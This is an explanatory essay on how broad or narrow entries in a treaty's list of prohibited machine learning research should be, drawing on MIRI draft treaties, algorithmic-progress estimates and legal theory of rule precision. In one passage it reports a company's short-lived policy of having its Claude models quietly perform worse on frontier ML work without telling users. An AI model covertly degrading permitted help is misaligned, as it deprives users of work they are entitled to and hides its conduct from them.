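# How broad or narrow the entries in a list of prohibited machine learning research should be

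## What is a prohibited research list, and what does the breadth of an entry decide?

A prohibited research list is the part of a law or treaty that names the kinds of scientific work it forbids. In artificial intelligence, such lists appear in proposals to halt or slow the development of the most capable systems. Governments have so far concentrated on computing hardware, because advanced chips are expensive, few companies make them, and an inspector can count them. Some proposals would restrict research as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft one such treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would forbid the largest training runs and the research that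 would let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

An entry is one item on such a list, including the words that define what it covers. It can name an entire field, a single technique, or something in between, and this breadth determines which projects have to stop and which new methods stay legal. Explaining this requires some terms from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer writes.

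### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the model, a computer runs it on a passage, measures how far the prediction was from the text that followed (an error researchers call the loss), adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

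The optimizer is the rule that turns this error into changes to the parameters. The simplest kind works out, for each parameter, the slope of the error (whether a small increase would raise or lower it, and how steeply) and then takes a step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope

Mathematicians call this a first-order method because it uses only the slope. A second-order optimizer also uses the curvature, which is how the slope changes from place to place, so it can take long steps where the slope is steady and short ones where it changes sharply. A full description of the curvature needs a number for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ numbers, which is too many to be practical, so second-order methods for large models use approximations.

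Most large language models use an internal design called the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Its central component compares each piece of text in the input with the others, and in training it can do this for a whole passage at once. Earlier recurrent networks had to process a passage one step at a time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the change let developers process far more text on their chips in the same time.

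A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers state the size of a training run as the total number of FLOP it uses. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters that learns from a trillion pieces of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted. This run falls between the two limits, so its developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.

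In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict general text. The later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour and reasoning. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process strengthens whatever succeeded. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

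Post-training can change a model a great deal while its pretraining loss stays about the same. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets OpenAI's published figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. A list that prohibited only pretraining methods would have left all of this work legal.

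### Why restrict research as well as computation

A developer can make a more capable model by using more computation or by using the same computation better. A cap on training runs limits only the first method. The second is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less computation, or more capability with the same computation. Researchers express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to bring the same benefit. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result has a gain of 2.

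How long a cap on computation would work by itself depends on how fast methods improve. Scher and colleagues relied on an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That study used results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula relating a model's loss to its parameters, training data and year of publication. It estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The study covered only pretraining, and it attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in those years to growth in computation rather than better methods.

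The threefold figure now belongs to history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold a year by a different route. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted a straight line:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the FLOP used in training, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since within a generation the methods stay the same and only the scale varies. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, because it was estimated from only three model families, and the yearly factor varies across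 them from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produce most of the effect, because if the first model to reach a level used far more computation than it needed, the next one looks like a breakthrough. That objection seems right about the frontier of efficiency, but for a treaty, it also matters how quickly others can repeat a computation-heavy result with much less computation.

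In December 2026, Kaplan published a chart of how the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models had changed over time. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan credits this to rapid algorithmic progress and concludes, as Radar Digital reports, that the size of a training run is no longer a good enough indicator of what the model can do.

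Suppose that on the day a treaty takes effect, training a dangerous capability requires 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft. If methods kept improving threefold a year, in a little over four years the compute needed would fall below 10²² FLOP, the level under which nobody monitors training. At sixfold a year it would take about two and a half years, and at fiftyfold about fourteen months. Scher and colleagues reason that if this continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They think it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

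They add two further reasons. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps, which would give the treaty's authorities little warning. They give the transformer as an example, which by the 2024 estimate was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. Second, some approach other than today's neural networks might succeed with far less computation, so limits on FLOP would not stop it.

One fair reply is that a cap on computation would itself slow the improvement of methods, because some methods help only in large models and nobody could use them at that scale under a cap. Sanderson and colleagues tested this by training small language models at two sizes, with and without various published innovations. One group of methods helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5. Another group did harm in the smaller models and had roughly no net effect as the models grew, which fits the idea that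 its benefits arrive at scale. They count the transformer among the methods that need scale. So a cap would probably block some of the largest advances but still allow a steady supply of smaller ones. The experiments used very small models and cannot show how large that supply would be after ten years under a treaty, but they make it hard to argue that a cap on computation would be enough by itself.

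### Field-level and technique-level entries

Once drafters decide to restrict research, they have to write down which research. Two example entries illustrate the choice, and both concern optimizers.

A field-level entry names a whole area of study, such as "optimization methods". In mathematics, optimization means searching for the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Training a language model, planning delivery routes and fitting a curve to measurements are all examples.

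A technique-level entry names a specific method, often for a specific kind of model. For example, "second-order optimizers for transformers" covers a project only if its optimizer uses curvature and its model is a transformer.

Over-inclusion means forbidding research when doing so does not serve the purpose of the prohibition. For example, a statistician might be working on a faster way to fit the model that a hospital uses to predict which patients will need to come back. The field-level entry would forbid this work because it is research on optimization methods, even though it brings nobody closer to a more capable general AI system.

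Under-inclusion is the opposite failure, where an entry misses research that the prohibition was meant to stop. Suppose a laboratory invents a new first-order optimizer that lets its transformers reach the same loss with half the computation. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 2, or several months of progress at the rates above. The technique-level entry does not apply because the new optimizer does not use curvature. The optimizer is a successor technique, meaning one that does the same job as the listed technique but falls outside the entry's wording.

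A narrow entry can cover harmless work, and a broad one can miss important research. The technique-level entry would cover a biologist who devises a second-order optimizer to train a tiny transformer on protein sequences, even if the work has little to do with general-purpose AI. The field-level entry would miss improvements in training data, which can matter more than those in optimization. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while changes to the models themselves, including optimizers, had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful data selection matters less in large models, so the proportions may not carry over. Even so, a ban on all optimization research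 would not cover someone who finds a better way to filter web pages.

### Breadth and vagueness

An entry's breadth is different from its vagueness, though people who object to a broad entry often call it vague. Breadth is how much work the entry covers, and vagueness is how often competent readers would disagree about whether it covers a given project.

"Optimization methods" is broad but fairly clear. There are borderline cases, such as whether a schedule for shrinking the step size during training is a method or just a setting, but most specialists would sort most papers the same way. The hospital statistician would know that the entry covered them. "Research that significantly advances AI" is less clear, because an official has to decide what counts as significant and predict what a project will find before anyone has done it. Narrowing the subject to "research that significantly advances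 optimizers for transformers" would cover far less research, but significance would be just as hard to judge.

The same distinction appears in a related debate. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much computation AI companies spend on making their models more capable, so they need to define that activity. They observe that counting all work at AI companies would meet all their requirements: it would slow progress, companies could not escape it by relabelling projects, and experts would agree on how to apply it. That definition is about as broad as possible, but it is not vague. They look for a narrower one because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their computation on safety, though they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They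 rule out a definition that depends on whether an activity will actually improve capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy, and "research that significantly advances AI" would require that kind of judgement.

Vagueness and excessive breadth need different remedies. A drafter can fix vagueness with definitions, examples and a body that rules on doubtful cases, but the entry may still prohibit much of the research in a statistics department. Narrowing an entry to one precisely described technique removes most of the doubt about what it covers, but it also shows researchers exactly what to change to stay outside it. Scher and colleagues want restrictions "as narrow as possible" but expect them to be "somewhat broad within AI". The drafter therefore has to decide how much detail an entry needs to stop methods that would defeat a cap on computation, including those nobody has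 invented yet, while leaving other research alone.

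## What have drafters proposed to prohibit, and in how much detail?

The existing drafts date from 2023 onward and come from people who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The drafters first proposed capping only computation and later proposed restricting research as well, but they still describe that research in very general terms.

### Two early drafts

In 2023, advocates of a worldwide cap on computation posted a draft treaty online that would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that makes advanced AI cheaper or quicker to develop, or that improves what AI can do. This definition is effect-based, meaning that it covers any method that has a stated result. It sets no minimum size for the improvement, and the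 treaty's definition of AI is loose enough to include a spam filter. A ban on "algorithmic improvement" would therefore have covered a large share of the machine learning papers published in any year.

The drafters defined the term but never used it in the obligations, so they did not write that ban. Instead, governments would have met in Geneva at least once a year to revise the cap. If methods improve sixfold a year, governments would have had to divide the cap by 216 over three years to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

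*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for 20 years, restricts some research based on who does it, not on its topic. One rule prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems. The rule applies only to "found systems", which come from a mathematical search rather than from a person writing code. One of the authors argued in an online discussion that this kept the burden small, because most ordinary software would be unaffected. A reader replied that the definition seemed to include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since training is itself a mathematical search for good parameters.

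The rule has also become broader, though its wording has not changed. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of how much the company's median researcher spends on coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code on their own. Daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. If an agent that codes an experiment counts as an AI improving another AI, the rule would now cover much of the research at OpenAI.

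### The two versions of Article VIII

The draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts research by subject. Its Article VIII has five categories, two of them about computer chips. The most important of the other three covers improvements to the "methods used to create frontier models" (the most capable models of their day). An improvement counts if it would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use.

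The drafters explain what those methods are in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, which is the nearest thing to a list of topics in any of these treaties. It includes:

- architectures
- optimizers
- tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads
- the selection and generation of training data
- ways of dividing a training run among many chips
- training algorithms, such as those for reinforcement learning

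The definition excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. Each item on the list is a whole field, and the list is open-ended, because the drafters wrote that it "includes but is not limited to" those items. The prohibition probably doesn't cover the hospital statistician who finds a faster way to fit a model, but only because nobody builds frontier models with that kind of method.

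Scher and colleagues published their revision in November 2025. They left the chip categories alone and narrowed nearly everything else.

| Subject | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
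| Decentralized training (one run spread over many sites) | All of it, and any training method optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All of it | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| AI chips | Better designs and better manufacturing | The same |
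| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if the work does not advance general abilities |

The November draft keeps the list of methods among its definitions, but the new Article VIII no longer refers to it. The restriction therefore no longer mentions "optimizers" and instead depends on how much a project would achieve.

Suppose a small laboratory is developing a first-order optimizer that would train language models with 10 percent less computation. The book's treaty restricts this work because it improves a frontier method and makes development more efficient. Under the November text, the laboratory could reasonably carry on, since few people would call 10 percent dramatic. But eleven such improvements, compounded, would cut the computation needed to less than a third, which is about a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. The drafters want to stop this "fast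 grind of algorithmic progress", but the November text's word "dramatically" fits a sudden jump like the transformer much better than a series of small steps.

Their commentary is broader than the clause it explains. They write that the prohibition must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", which is close to the book's version and would include the 10 percent optimizer. They also want it to cover algorithms for running a finished model, although the clause mentions only training methods. Anyone applying the treaty would have to choose between the clause and the commentary.

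In the second project, a hospital team trains a model to read chest X-rays and finds a better way to choose the training images. Data selection is on the book's list of methods. The book's treaty restricts the technique if it works by scoring any kind of training example for how much a model learns from it, but a technique that works only on X-rays is hard to call an improvement to how anyone builds frontier models. The November draft exempts medical diagnosis unless the work advances general cognitive abilities. A scoring method that also works on web text might do that, so the team could put its exemption at risk by saying in its paper that the method applies widely.

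Read strictly, the exemption adds very little to the November draft. It protects application research that does not advance general abilities, but the draft restricts only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence, so most of that work was already allowed. The exemption's practical value is probably in encouraging officials to allow research in doubtful cases.

The third project is a program that plans factory shifts using handwritten rules, without machine learning. Both drafts define AI to include systems that perform tasks requiring planning. The book's treaty restricts all research into AI beyond machine learning, however harmless, so it covers this project. Scher and colleagues admit that the definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and say it should not apply to things like spellcheck. Their draft does not restrict the shift planner, because the program does not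 advance progress toward superintelligence.

That change also has a drawback. Scher and colleagues would restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI or older rule-based AI, if they "seem likely to lead to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If such an approach needed far less computation than today's methods, the authorities might have little time to act between the first convincing evidence and the arrival of ASI.

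The research clauses are much less exact than the rest of these treaties. Both drafts require monitoring for chip clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They also give the connection speed at which separate machines count as one cluster, and name server models as examples. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters explain that they kept best-guess numbers in the text to make it feel more concrete. The research clauses don't include even a guessed number. A drafter could easily add one, for example by restricting any method with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5. Applying it would be harder, because nobody knows a method's gain before testing it, and the gain can change with the size of the model.

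### Who would fill in the detail

Both drafts leave the detail to a Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative. The division sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but governments monitor it and the division can review it. Prohibited research (the book's treaty calls it "banned") has to stop, and member states may not fund, host, teach or publish it.

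So a project can be restricted without being illegal. This makes a broad entry easier to accept, since the division could treat most optimizer research as controlled and prohibit only a small part of it. Most researchers would then face paperwork and inspection instead of a ban. But neither draft gives the division a test for telling controlled research from prohibited research. Under the book's treaty, the 10 percent optimizer might be in either class, and its inventors would have to ask which one.

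The division can answer such questions and can also change the definitions. In the November draft, it belongs to a larger technical body whose Director-General can immediately change what counts as restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The Director-General could therefore restrict a new technique within a day of hearing about it, and either government could end the restriction a month later by withholding approval. It is less clear whether the ordinary procedure for changing technical definitions applies here, because its list of articles omits Article VIII. The omission looks like an oversight, since Article VIII refers to the procedure.

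The November draft also adds a list of permitted techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code before a run starts. Drafters therefore have much less need to predict successor techniques. A new optimizer, for example, is barred from these runs because nobody has approved it, even if no drafter foresaw it. The whitelist is the only place where the draft calls for a list of specific techniques, though Scher and colleagues do not suggest what it should include.

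A serious limit of the whitelist is that it controls the use of methods in larger runs but does not stop anyone from inventing them in smaller ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in them on fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the level at which the whitelist begins to apply, so the treaty would still depend on Article VIII to stop such work.

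### The state of drafting in 2026

No technique-level list of prohibited AI research appears to have been published as of December 2026. In an online discussion, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen described Article VIII of the November draft treaty as a committee that decides what counts as research toward human-level AI and bans it, and he suggested some possible tests for the committee to use. A co-author of the draft replied that they "don't have good answers" about the article's details, and expected to spend a couple of months on the question if it became their next big project.

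Later texts have not supplied the details. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, repeats the November wording, including "significantly" and "dramatically". Scher's verification paper, written the following month, catalogues 28 ways to check compliance but puts the choice of restricted topics outside its scope. (It uses "restricted research" to mean only banned research, whereas the treaty also includes controlled research.) However, one of its examples suggests a broad reading, because an automated code reviewer reports that some code "implements a novel training algorithm" and is therefore restricted research. By that standard, a new training algorithm would be restricted however small the improvement.

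*The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, builds on the same treaty. Its examples of research to restrict are work that increases general-purpose capabilities and work that advances distributed training. The first is about as broad as an entry can be without covering all of AI.

One company did name topics. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that safeguards in its new Claude models would make them less effective at helping with frontier language model development. Willison quotes the announcement, which gave as examples "pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design" (accelerators are chips for machine learning). These are all fields, but Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect only about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. A field-level entry can therefore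 have a small reach if it applies only to frontier work. Anthropic would not have told users when the safeguards were active. Willison objected to that secrecy and to a company slowing down research that might conflict with its own goals. Anthropic walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers.

Most of the policy proposals of 2026 put duties on companies and their models, which requires much less sorting of research by subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Anthropic's June framework (2026) similarly calls for developers to test their most capable models and disclose the results. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible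 Innovation (ARI), would have developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. A September statement on the New York State Assembly (2026) website proposes that the laboratories negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, and so decide what it covers.

Governments have also acted on particular models. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in June effectively restricted the deployment of one group of Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back another temporarily. Such actions don't require officials to classify research methods, for example by deciding whether a new optimizer counts as second-order.

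These plans have a different aim from the treaties, and it is easier to achieve. Amodei wants to slow progress at the frontier and opposes a general pause, so his plan would not necessarily fail if a university found a way to halve training costs. The MIRI drafters would count that as a failure, because they want capabilities to stay where they are for what could be decades.

Even so, Amodei's plan requires a definition of helping to build a model. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. Suppose a company uses its new model during the wait to remove duplicate pages from a text collection, and later trains the next model on that collection. Someone has to decide whether removing the duplicates counts as helping to build the next model.

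## How does a drafter weigh catching too much against missing too much?

Whether removing duplicate pages counts as helping to build a model is a new example of an old drafting problem. Tax codes, drug laws and safety regulations also have to describe conduct in advance, and none does so perfectly. Legal scholars have developed ways to compare the resulting mistakes. Their examples mostly involve drivers, pilots and polluters, but much of the reasoning also applies to research.

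### Why every entry misfires

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalization that officials follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well and allows some adults who drive badly. If officials could ignore the age limit and judge each driver separately, it would be only a rule of thumb.

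Similarly, a research list is meant to stop work that would defeat a cap on computation, and the entry "optimization methods" is a guess about where such work happens. The entry also covers the hospital statistician, whose work has no bearing on the cap.

Schauer also observes that large categories are more likely than small ones to cover both too much and too little. A narrow, technique-level entry still creates a very large category, because everything the list leaves out stays legal. An entry for "second-order optimizers for transformers" forbids little research by mistake, but it allows a lot of research that should be prohibited.

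Officials can narrow an overly broad rule more easily than they can extend an overly narrow one. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few people would object. Turning away a customer's pig, on the grounds that pigs are just as much trouble, extends the rule and looks like a larger claim of power. A court may also presume that lawmakers who didn't mention pigs meant to allow them.

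For a research list, it is easier to exempt harmless work from a broad entry than to stretch a narrow entry to cover new work, which favours starting broad. The Research Controls division in the MIRI treaty could easily exempt a statistician whose harmless work fell under an entry. It would find it harder to tell a laboratory that an entry on second-order optimizers also covered its new first-order one. The November draft avoids some of this difficulty by letting the Director-General add to the restricted research openly. Schauer cautions that the asymmetry depends on which misuse of official power one fears more. A scientist might reasonably object that nobody should need an exemption to do harmless statistics.

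### What makes wording precise

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) separates three meanings of "precise". A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it to a real case without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the drafter wanted. Diver's example is several versions of a rule on when airline pilots must retire, and each has a counterpart in research.

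| Pilot rule | Research counterpart | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after a sixtieth birthday | Nobody may develop second-order optimizers for transformers | Clear and quick to apply | Often gives the wrong result |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may do research that significantly advances AI | Close to the purpose | People disagree about what it covers |
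| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match an entry in a set of tables | The same, with tables of method, model size, computation used and measured gain | Objective, and possibly accurate | Slow and difficult to apply |

"Optimization methods" also belongs in the first row. Both example entries are transparent, but neither is congruent, since one mostly catches too much and the other mostly misses too much.

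Exceptions don't solve this. If the rule exempts healthy pilots over sixty, someone has to define "healthy", and the same three problems come back. The November treaty's exemption for medical and other applications has this weakness because it depends on whether the work advances "general" abilities.

Diver suggests a way to measure the three qualities, though he considers the results only an expensive proxy for them. To apply his method to research, a drafter could give machine learning researchers a draft entry and, say, a hundred project descriptions, and ask which projects the entry covers. Their agreement with the drafter's answers would measure congruence, their agreement with one another would measure transparency, and the time they took would measure accessibility. The test would be inexpensive for a treaty meant to last decades.

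### What precision costs

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner treat the precision of a rule as an economic choice. Diver adapts their classification into four kinds of cost and benefit: how well people comply, how often the rule covers too much or too little, what it takes to write and agree on the rule, and what it takes to apply it.

Two of Diver's considerations conflict when applied to a research list. He expects clear wording where people can easily hide a harmful act, as with illegal fishing, and algorithmic research is easy to hide because much of it needs only a few chips. But he also expects flexible or intricate rules where a wrong classification would do great harm, and here it could block a medical advance or allow a method that defeats the treaty.

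The more negotiators there are and the more their values differ, the more attractive vague wording becomes, because it leaves them less to agree on. The United States and China could both sign a ban on "dramatic" efficiency gains without settling whether it covers a particular optimizer. The MIRI drafters chose "dramatic" without having to negotiate it, and real negotiations would probably produce more words like it.

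An agency with thousands of cases, however, needs a test that its staff can apply quickly. Diver finds that agencies tend to use clearer wording for prohibitions than for licensing rules, which are addressed more to the officials who grant the licences. By that reasoning, the treaty could define "controlled" research loosely, because officials would review those projects anyway, but should define "prohibited" research much more precisely. The current drafts use the same words for both kinds of research.

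Another drawback of specific entries is that drafters need expert help to write them. *General and Specific Legal Rules* models a regulator that has to get information from the parties it regulates and may end up with rules that reflect their private interests. In some cases in the model, society does better if the regulator can adopt only one rule for many activities. The people who know which optimizers matter mostly work at AI companies, and a company could recommend listing the techniques its rivals depend on. A broad entry such as "optimization methods" gives companies less to lobby over.

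### Settling the content before or after

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A law can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it can ban releases of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide later which substances count. Lawyers call the list a rule and the general ban a standard. The court's answer could be as detailed as the list or much cruder.

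The word "dramatically" in the November treaty sets a standard, and standards work badly for discoveries. A court can fine a factory after a spill and make it clean up the river, but once a laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, no ruling can make other researchers forget it. Officials would therefore have to rule before the experiment, when nobody knows how large the gain will be.

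Listing everything in advance also has limits. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) explain in *Catalogs* that a detailed rule takes a lot of work to write, so it is worthwhile for conduct that recurs in much the same form, such as speeding. Small improvements to optimizers probably recur often enough to justify one. A replacement for the transformer might come once in a decade, and nobody could describe it beforehand.

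A long technical list would also burden fewer people than its length suggests. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never learn these rules and lose nothing, while the few firms that regularly carry such materials study them closely. Likewise, a biologist could ignore forty pages of definitions if the first page made clear that the list covered only large language models.

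Parchomovsky and Stein describe an intermediate form, the catalog, which names some examples and then adds "and the like". Courts decide what else a catalog covers by its resemblance to the examples, even when the law's purpose would favor a different result. In one Washington, D.C., case, a man had beaten his wife's head against a toilet bowl, and the question was whether the bowl was a "dangerous weapon". The statute listed guns, knives, blackjacks and similar things. The court accepted that a fixed bowl could injure someone just as badly as a loose one, but held that it was not a dangerous weapon because nothing on the list was stationary.

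A list of prohibited research might include "second-order optimizers, quasi-second-order optimizers and similar methods". A first-order optimizer that saved just as much computation would probably not be covered, because "similar methods" would be read as methods that share what the listed examples have in common. The list of methods in the book's treaty, which runs from architectures to tokenizers, would cover much more, because its examples share only their use in building models.

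### An invented comparison

Made-up numbers can show the tradeoff between catching too much and missing too much. Suppose there are 1,000 machine learning projects, of which 20 would advance the capabilities the treaty is meant to freeze and the other 980 are harmless.

| Invented illustration | Field-level entry | Technique-level entry |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant projects caught | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
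| Harmless projects caught | 400 of 980 | 5 of 980 |
| Precision | 18/418, or 4.3% | 5/10, or 50% |
| Recall | 18/20, or 90% | 5/20, or 25% |

An entry's precision is the share of the projects it catches that are relevant, and its recall is the share of relevant projects that it catches. The technique-level entry has far better precision and far worse recall, so the choice depends on how bad it is to catch an irrelevant project compared with missing a relevant one.

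Let *m* be the cost of missing one relevant project and *h* the cost of blocking one harmless one. The total costs are:

field-level entry: 2*m* + 400*h*

technique-level entry: 15*m* + 5*h*

The field-level entry misses 13 fewer relevant projects but blocks 395 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if missing one relevant project is more than about 30 times as bad as blocking one harmless project (13*m* > 395*h*, and 395/13 ≈ 30.4).

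The same method can compare more extreme policies. Having no list at all does 20*m* of harm, and is the best choice if a miss does less harm than a wrongful block. Banning all 1,000 projects does 980*h* of harm, and becomes the best choice once a miss does more than 290 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Someone who believes that a single missed method could lead to human extinction would put the ratio far above 290, so by this calculation they should ban machine learning research altogether. Scher and colleagues hold roughly that belief but still want narrow restrictions. Their position can be consistent if a total ban would be impossible to agree on or enforce, but the calculation doesn't account for those obstacles.

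The ratio also depends on what happens to a project once an entry covers it. Suppose the treaty treats optimizer research as controlled, officials sort every project correctly, and harmless projects face only paperwork and delay, which do a tenth as much harm as a block. The total harm is then 40*h* for the 400 harmless projects and 0.5*h* for the 5. The field-level entry is better if a miss does more than about 3 times as much harm as a block. Good reviewers could therefore make a broad entry much easier to justify, though no real reviewers would sort every project correctly.

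### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that all relevant projects matter equally. But one of them could be an advance as large as the transformer, while many others bring gains of only a few percent. Suppose 19 of the 20 relevant projects would each make training 5 percent more efficient, and the last would make it five times as efficient. If the field-level entry, with 90 percent recall, misses the big one and one small one, efficiency still improves 5.25-fold. If the technique-level entry, with only 25 percent recall, catches the big one and misses 15 small ones, it does much better, because efficiency improves only about 2.1-fold (1.05 multiplied by itself 15 times).

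Harmless projects vary in value too. One of the 400 might have led to a much better way of detecting cancer, or of checking whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. A government can at least lift a block and let the team start again, though patients may suffer from the delay. The calculation also includes only projects that officials stop. Parchomovsky and Stein note that uncertain laws discourage people from doing legal things, and a student who picks another subject to be safe would not be counted among the 400.

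A more basic problem is that the numbers describe research before the list exists. Once the list is published, some researchers will stop, but others will look for a substitute that it doesn't cover. Kaplow notes that people devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands in tax law, and bans on individual drugs were also followed by substitution.

Suppose four of the five relevant teams that the technique-level entry catches switch to optimizers that don't use curvature and do just as well. The entry's recall drops from 25 percent to 5 percent, but it still blocks five harmless projects. It is now better than no list only if missing a relevant project is more than five times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Before the switch, a miss only had to be worse than a wrongful block.

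Researchers can also move outside a broad entry, though they have to change their work more to do so. If 6 of the 18 relevant teams under "optimization methods" switch to improving training data and succeed, the entry's recall falls from 90 to 60 percent. It then catches 11 more relevant projects than the narrow entry instead of 13, so the break-even ratio rises from 30 to 36. Substitution therefore makes both entries worse and doesn't automatically favour the broad one. The result depends on how easily researchers can do equally good work outside each entry, which a survey of their current projects cannot measure.

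A ban on one technique can still slow progress when researchers switch to another, because the replacement may take two years to find or work only half as well. But anyone can learn from a detailed list of forbidden techniques which ones the experts consider most promising.

### Fair notice

A government that wants to imprison people for prohibited research also has to warn them clearly what is prohibited. In the United States this requirement comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Parchomovsky and Stein quote the Supreme Court's 1926 test, under which a law is void if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Under a related principle, the rule of lenity, courts should choose the narrowest reading when a criminal law has several plausible ones.

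Both principles address vagueness, not breadth, so "research that significantly advances AI" is much more vulnerable to them than "optimization methods". Lenity would still narrow a broad entry slightly, because a court would probably exclude borderline cases such as step-size schedules.

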